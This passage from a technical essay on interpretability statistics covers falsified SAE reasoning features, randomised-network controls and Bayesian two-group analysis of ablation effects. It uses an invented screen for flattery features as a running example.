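Even a feature with a large effect can have a misleading label. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined supposed "reasoning features" in 22 combinations of network, layer and data set. In each, they kept the 100 SAE features whose activity on step-by-step reasoning most exceeded their activity on ordinary text. They counted a feature as genuine only if it was active on reasoning, stayed inactive on non-reasoning text that contained phrases like "therefore", and stayed active when the reasoning was reworded.

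They first inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination. Gemini 3 Pro then looked for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but would activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning so that the feature no longer activated. None of the 248 features met the criteria.

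This is strong evidence against naming a feature based on a ranking, but weaker evidence that the networks have no reasoning features. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each feature, so a feature that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly could still have failed. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning might be spread over many features. They call the effects of steering minimal or slightly harmful, yet steering one of the three features they tried cut accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent. That could mean the feature matters for reasoning, or only that such strong steering damages the network.

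Their theory suggests why SAEs might favour surface cues. A recurring word like "wait" lies along one direction in every reasoning text, while the rest of the reasoning varies between texts and spreads thinly over many directions. A penalty on activation keeps the strong component and removes the weak ones.

Flattery has recurring cues, such as the phrase "great question". A feature for that phrase could easily reach a PIP of 0.999. The researcher can test the feature by adding the phrase to blunt responses and removing it from flattering ones.

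### Controls with randomised networks

The BERT experiment with random weights showed that activations can predict a label in a network that has learned nothing. A convincing description of a feature does not rule this out. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. They had a language model describe each feature from examples, then scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

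As with BERT, the likely reason is that random networks pass along information about their input, since scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input with fresh noise. However, among the smallest networks, the trained ones scored clearly higher than the random ones. Features in later layers also responded to a wider range of tokens in trained networks than in random ones, where they still responded to only one or a few.

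The SAE also needs a control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real networks while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the network, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Passing an intervention test therefore does not show that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

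*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. The researcher applies the whole analysis to B randomised copies and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that do at least as well as the real network)/(B + 1)

For flattery, this means running the same prompts and responses through 20 randomised copies, training an SAE on each, and repeating the screen with the original scores. The networks could be compared on how accurately their selected features predict flattery on new prompts. If the real network beats all 20 copies, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours per SAE on one graphics processor, so 20 would take about 240 hours.

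How much of the network to randomise depends on the claim. In another of the paper's experiments, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The token embeddings, the network's first representation of the words, explained about 45 per cent of the variation. When the embeddings were kept and the later layers randomised, the share explained fell to about 38 per cent by the last layer, whereas the trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings. The trained network had therefore learned something about geography beyond its embeddings, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

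### Four kinds of error

The same paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability finding can fail. The flattery examples here are new.

| Failure | Example in the flattery screen | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A noise feature passes by chance | Multiplicity correction, more prompts, repeated SAE training |
| Misspecification | Praise predicts flattery only when the user wrote the text under discussion, which a sum of separate effects cannot express | Checking predictions on new prompts, adding interactions |
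| Non-identifiability | Two different explanations fit equally well | Reporting both, or finding an intervention that separates them |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A correlation appears in the paper as a cause | Measuring the quantity in the claim, randomised networks |

A multiplicity correction deals with part of the first row. Collecting more prompts also helps mainly with that row, and it can make the other problems more dangerous by making the researcher more confident in a wrong conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four problems. When several incompatible explanations fit, the choice among them depends on arbitrary details of the method, and having more candidate explanations makes it more likely that a false one fits.

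### Intervention effects as data

The mismatch between prediction and cause is the easiest to fix, because the Bayesian analysis works equally well on intervention effects. Suppose the researcher runs the network on a new set of prompts with and without feature j ablated, and records the change in the flattery score for each prompt. The average change D̂ⱼ estimates the intervention effect Dⱼ, and the variation between prompts gives the standard error sⱼ of this estimate.

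The next step is to put a prior on the true effects. The two-group form that Scott and colleagues used for pairs of neurons, which *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) describes in general, suits ablations too. An exact zero would be a poor null here, because ablating an active feature nearly always changes the output a little. The null group can instead have effects of a negligible size δ, and the other group effects of a typical size τ:

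Dⱼ ~ N(0, δ²) with probability 1 − q

Dⱼ ~ N(0, τ²) with probability q

The posterior odds that feature j belongs to the second group are then

q/(1 − q) × N(D̂ⱼ; 0, τ² + sⱼ²)/N(D̂ⱼ; 0, δ² + sⱼ²)

where N(x; 0, v) is the height at x of a normal curve with mean 0 and variance v. The following invented example uses a ten-point flattery scale with δ = 0.02, τ = 0.3 and q = 0.1.

| Feature | Change when ablated | Standard error | Probability of a real effect | Shrunken estimate |
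|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.05 | above 0.999 | −0.29 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.84 | −0.09 |
| 3 | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −0.03 | 0.005 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

The estimates for features 1 and 4 are both six standard errors from zero, so a test of the exact null would treat them alike. The two-group analysis classifies the first effect as real and the fourth as negligible. Feature 3 has the same estimate as feature 1, but its standard error is too large for the analysis to classify it either way. The analysis also gives each feature a probability and a shrunken estimate, which e-values from ablations do not provide.

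The researcher can estimate q and τ from the data if there are enough features. *False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) does this with the same two inputs per case, an estimate and its standard error. The method assumes only that the distribution of true effects has a single peak at zero, which the prior above satisfies. When that assumption failed in simulations in *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology*, the FDR rose only slightly. Nine selected features would be too few, but ablating a few hundred others, chosen at random from the dictionary, would show how large ordinary effects are.

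With gradients, the researcher can start from the whole dictionary, since one backward pass per prompt gives an approximate ablation effect for every feature. The prior must then account for all 32,768 features, and the researcher should confirm the best candidates with real ablations. Gradients also require a score that the network itself computes, such as the log-probability of a flattering reply minus that of a blunt one, because a rating from an outside judge has no gradient.

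An average effect can hide a lot of variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, replaced the signal along one connection in GPT-2 small and found that the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its mean. With 100 prompts, the standard error would be only 5 per cent of the mean, so such an effect is easy to detect, but its size on any particular prompt remains uncertain. Gradient estimates were noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean.

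An ablation can also change the output just by disturbing the network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this in a vision network by making edits that match the ablation in size and location but are unrelated to what the ablated part computed. In the flattery study, the researcher could subtract the average effect of such edits from D̂ⱼ before computing the posterior.

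### When pathways back each other up

Single ablations can miss a cause completely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, a network whose input is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Ablating either component alone leaves the output unchanged, but ablating both forces it to 0. The two-group analysis would assign a high probability to both single-ablation effects being negligible. That would be correct, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from it that neither component matters.

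Real networks behave similarly. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating one SAE feature rarely changed the behaviour known to be tied to it, so the researchers relied on steering instead. When other components seem to make up for a missing one, researchers call it self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this compensation is already present before the ablation. They studied how four language networks judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Other neurons opposed these core neurons even in the intact network, and their opposition faded as the core signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from lowering the margin for the correct answer by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core signal. Within the normal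 range of activations, each responding neuron followed a straight line,

contribution = own effect + γ × strength of the core signal

with a negative γ for the neurons that opposed the core. Of 81 neurons and other directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the small effect of an ablation correctly shows how much flattery would fall if someone removed the feature, but it understates how much the feature was contributing in the intact network, because removing the feature also removes the opposition to it. Ablating the feature at several strengths and measuring the opposing components each time would separate these two quantities.

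Redundancy can also make the effects of single ablations sum to more than the effect of ablating both components together. If the output in the minimal example were 1 only when both components were 1, ablating either would remove the whole effect, and adding the two effects would count it twice. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites an earlier study of 20 pairs of related SAE features in a biology network. In every pair, joint ablation had less effect than the sum of the two single ablations, and the median ratio of the joint effect to that sum was 0.74.

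Testing combinations reveals both problems. Nine selected features have only 512 subsets, so the researcher can ablate every one. To find backups outside the selected list, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a known set of components, then looks for others whose ablation now has a larger effect. The researcher should also ablate near-copies in the same credible set together, since each could hide the effect of ablating the others.

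### Probabilities for whole explanations

The next step after combinations of features is a posterior over complete explanations, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes as future work. In its framework, an explanation is a simplified model that stands in for the network and predicts the answers to a stated set of questions, including what happens under particular interventions. The researcher would give each explanation a prior probability, perhaps favouring simple ones, and update that probability according to how well the explanation predicts the network's observed behaviour. The result would be a credible set of explanations rather than a single one.

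In the minimal network, there are four possible explanations of the output: neither component produces it, only A does, only B does, or both do. The beta-binomial(1,1) prior gives them probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Ordinary runs rule out the first, which leaves 1/4 for A alone, 1/4 for B alone and 1/2 for both. More ordinary runs would not change these figures, because the three remaining explanations predict the same output in all of them. A 95 per cent credible set therefore has to include all three.

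No exchangeable prior could distinguish between A and B either, but interventions can settle the question. When the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation with only B. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A, so the remaining explanation has probability 1.

Large networks are much harder because every short explanation is only approximately right. The researcher has to decide how improbable a given prediction error is, which determines how quickly the posterior settles on one explanation. The proposal gives no method for deciding this. Méloux and colleagues suggest a rough approximation to a posterior over circuits, the small sets of connections that researchers extract to explain a behaviour. They extracted one circuit from each of 100 resampled data sets and used the collection as the approximation. On average, two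 circuits shared 56 per cent of the connections that appeared in either. This method captures the variation due to sampling, but it tests no new interventions, so it cannot distinguish explanations that make the same predictions for all the existing ones.

A posterior over explanations also covers only those the researcher included. If all of them are wrong, the posterior can still concentrate on the least inaccurate one, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting how far the best explanation's predictions are from the network's behaviour.
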